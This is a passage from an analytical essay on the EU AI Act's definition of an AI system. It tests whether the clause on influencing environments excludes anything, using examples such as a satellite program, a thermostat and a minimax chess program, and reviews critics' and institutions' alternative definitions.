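The filter reading can be tested on several kinds of software that the Commission's guidelines describe as outside the definition. If the clause did much filtering, some of this software should fail to satisfy it. The table covers four of the Commission's examples and a simple thermostat, which the guidelines don't mention. The thermostat follows one fixed rule, turning on the heating when the room falls below 19°C.

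| System | What its output can influence | Why it falls outside the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite program that allocates bandwidth and power | The connections of customers in different regions | It infers, but the Commission regards it as basic data processing |
| Sales dashboard | What managers do after reading it | It presents data without learning, reasoning or modelling |
| Minimax chess program | The position on the board | It applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
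| Forecast that repeats the average past price | What an analyst or investor does next | A basic statistical rule can match its performance |
| Rule-based thermostat | The boiler and the temperature of the room | People wrote its only rule |

All five can influence an environment. The reasons in the last column all concern inference, the fifth of the European Commission's seven elements. The Commission lists the excluded systems under that element and never relies on a lack of influence to exclude them.

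The satellite program is the strongest evidence against the filter reading. Its machine-learning models predict network traffic and adjust the power and bandwidth given to each transponder, the satellite equipment that relays signals. A customer's connection can improve or slow down without anyone acting on the output, so the program is "active" in the ordinary sense. The Commission accepts that such systems can infer, but excludes them because, in its view, they do not go beyond "basic data processing", a phrase from recital 12. They perform about as well as established methods, and their adjustments improve computational performance without changing how they make decisions.

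The dashboard is the best candidate for a passive system. It shows total sales, regional averages and trends, and the Commission notes that it does not recommend how to improve sales or which products to promote. But a manager who sees sales falling in one region may send more staff there, and influence through a person satisfies the clause. Adding recommendations wouldn't necessarily make the dashboard an AI system. The Commission notes that non-AI software can also make recommendations, so a dashboard with a fixed rule that recommends promoting last month's worst seller would probably still fall outside the definition.

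A minimax chess program looks ahead through possible moves, assuming that its opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and uses a formula to score the resulting positions. It influences a game board in the same way as AlphaGo Zero, one of the OECD's examples of an AI system, but people wrote its method, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned how to play. The Commission's reasoning here is open to dispute, because minimax is a search method and paragraph 39 of the guidelines lists search among the techniques that enable inference. That dispute is about inference, not the program's influence on the board.

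A thermostat fits the agent model better than many AI systems do, since it has a sensor and an actuator and changes a physical environment without human help. It falls outside the Act because recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Groß similarly argues that a heating controller that compares actual with target values and adjusts itself is not an AI system. A thermostat that learned a household's routine from data might well be an AI system, even though it would control the same boiler.

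### Outputs that go nowhere

The clause excludes something by itself only if a system can infer but cannot influence anything. A trained model stored on a disconnected disk is not an example, because it receives no input and generates no output, and so already fails the earlier parts of the definition.

A better example is a computer that runs a model and immediately deletes every answer. An engineer might do this to measure how hot the processor gets. The computer receives input and infers outputs, but no person or other program reads them. The heat is an effect of running the model, not of what its answers contain. The clause excludes this system if "can influence" depends on a system's normal setting, but not if it is enough that somebody could read the answers under different circumstances.

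The choice matters little because customers have no obvious reason to buy a system that discards its results, and the clause would cover the same computer as soon as someone connected it to a screen or another program.

### Does the clause separate models from systems?

Whether a stored model counts as an AI system is a more practical question, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Recital 97 states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. The Commission's guidelines on the definition do not cover the difference between models and systems.

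Sun and colleagues distinguish AI systems from models partly by influence. In their view, a system receives input from an environment and influences it, while a model alone can do neither. In a game-playing program, for example, the model produces a probability for each possible action, and other parts of the system carry out an action. Sun and colleagues therefore criticise the OECD's 2022 classification framework for describing models as interacting with environments.

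This explains well why recital 97 mentions an interface, which lets an output leave the computer, but it doesn't show that the closing clause can draw the boundary. The clause covers indirect influence, so a credit score counts even though a bank must act on it. One could similarly argue that a model influences the world through whatever interface someone attaches to it. To reject that argument, a court would first have to decide which components belong to the system, a question that recital 97 addresses directly and the clause does not.

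For present-day neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose a boundary between model and system that is easier to check. The model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, which specifies how a computer uses them. The system adds an interface that exchanges inputs and outputs with an environment, and the configuration that connects the parts. In a chatbot, the model includes the trained parameters but not the standing instructions on how to behave or the database of documents the chatbot searches.

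Under this test, a company that connects such a database to another firm's model has changed the system but not the model. This distinction is useful because the Act gives model providers and system providers different duties. An inspector could look for an interface without working out what the outputs might influence. But the proposal applies only to neural networks, so it doesn't help with older software such as the chess program.

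### Is the definition too broad?

Critics who think the Act covers too much software have paid little attention to the closing clause. In *More Than Meets The AI*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued that the Commission's draft would regulate most software. They reduced the draft definition to two criteria: the developer had used a technique on the Act's list, and the software generated output for human-defined objectives. They left out the words about influence, and called the output criterion "almost meaningless" because it seemed to exclude only software that had no human designer or produced no output.

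One of their examples is a school that uses an Excel macro, a small script inside a spreadsheet, to check whether an applicant's postcode is in its catchment area. They argued that the draft would make the macro an AI system, and a high-risk one because it helps determine access to education. The words about influence would not have excluded the macro, since it can affect where a child is educated. The final Act probably does exclude it, because the Act has no list of techniques and recital 12 excludes systems based on rules that only people have defined.

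In *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I*, Barczentewicz and Stout (2024) still worried that "inferring" in the final text could cover nearly all software on a broad reading, and that even recital 12 might not exclude a program if an AI coding tool had written some of its rules. This matters more as AI writes more code. Read literally, the recital's exclusion would apply to a thermostat with a human-written rule but not to an identical one whose rule came from a coding assistant. The second thermostat still wouldn't infer anything in use, so it would be odd to call it an AI system. Barczentewicz and Stout prefer to rely on laws aimed at specific harms, such as copyright law.

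Defenders of a broad definition reply that harm depends much more on what people use a system for than on the technique inside it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights organisation, gives the example of logistic regression, an old statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, which the guidelines mention among the methods they exclude. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the Act covers logistic regression when an authority uses it to decide who is eligible for public assistance. ICCL also objects to the Commission's reasons for excluding systems, including a method's long use and a system's simple performance, neither of which lessens the harm to someone wrongly refused benefits.

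Boone (2025), in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, also favours a broad definition to accommodate future technology, and would focus it on systems that make predictions, recommendations and decisions.

The closing clause is the part of the definition concerned with effects, but it sets no threshold for how serious they must be, so it doesn't exclude systems whose effects are trivial. A program that moves an email to a spam folder and one that refuses benefits both satisfy it. Weitzel finds the same weakness in the list of outputs, arguing that a parole system that only predicts reoffending is more dangerous than Netflix's recommendations, although the word "recommendations" describes only Netflix's output.

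The Act deals with seriousness elsewhere, through its risk categories (guidelines, paragraph 63). Linklaters describes the Act as "inch wide; mile deep" and considers the definition "largely academic" outside the regulated uses. Within those uses, the firm expects technology sophisticated enough that it will often clearly be AI.

This answers the complaint about breadth for most software, but it works less well for simple programs with serious uses, such as the school's macro or a benefits formula. For these programs, the definition can decide whether the high-risk duties apply. Both plainly influence people's lives, so whether they count as AI systems has to depend on the definition's inference requirement.

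Weitzel thinks inference is too vague to narrow the definition. Alan Turing showed that a machine limited to a few elementary operations can reproduce any computation. Weitzel concludes that even a large language model is just a lot of "basic data processing", which would make recital 12's distinction incoherent. He is right that the phrase is a poor one, but Turing's result concerns what simple operations can compute, not where a program's rules come from. There is still a difference between a rule that someone wrote and a rule that a computer derived from data, and Weitzel relies on a similar difference when he suggests that regulators focus on machine learning. The inference requirement can therefore narrow the definition considerably, though the Commission has made the boundary harder to find by excluding some systems that do learn from data, such as the satellite program.

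### Alternative definitions

CAIDP Europe, the European arm of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suggested a definition that drops inference but keeps the closing clause. It covers machine-based systems whose outputs "may mimic human behaviour and can influence physical or virtual environments". Because "may" makes the mimicry optional, only the closing clause limits which outputs count, and the thermostat, the Excel macro and everything else in the table would qualify.

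The European Law Institute (ELI), an association that works on improving European law, took nearly the opposite approach. In December 2024 it sent the Commission a response drafted by the law professor Christiane Wendehorst and the AI researcher Bernhard Nessler, as the European Law Institute's *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024) records. They proposed a "three-factor approach", which the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) summarises:

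- how much data or specialist knowledge went into developing the system
- how much know-how the system creates while operating
- how far its outputs are formally indeterminate, meaning that a task has no single correct answer.

None of the factors concerns influence on an environment. Groß, who recommends the approach, illustrates the last factor with a tax calculator and an automated credit rating. For a given income and fixed tax rates, there is one correct amount of tax, whereas a credit rating leaves room for judgement. Both outputs can cost somebody money, so the two programs could not be distinguished by their influence.

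The three factors might also lead to different results from the Commission's. The thermostat would stay outside the definition because it has none of them to a significant degree. The satellite program could well fall within it, because the program learned from data and adjusts itself in use, even though its influence would be the same. At the ELI's webinar in February 2025, Wendehorst and Nessler discussed spelling and grammar checkers as simple tools that might wrongly count as AI under the guidelines.

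Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, focus more on what regulators should examine in the systems the Act covers than on which systems it covers. They regard the present definition as conceptual, sufficient to establish regulators' authority but not to regulate AI in practice. They propose adding an operational definition based on features that stay the same as technology changes. Their framework divides AI products into decision models, data and an interface, and identifies nine issues for regulators across them. Influence on an environment is not one of the three parts. The nearest equivalent is the interface, which Sun and colleagues also chose when they needed a definition that people could apply to real products.
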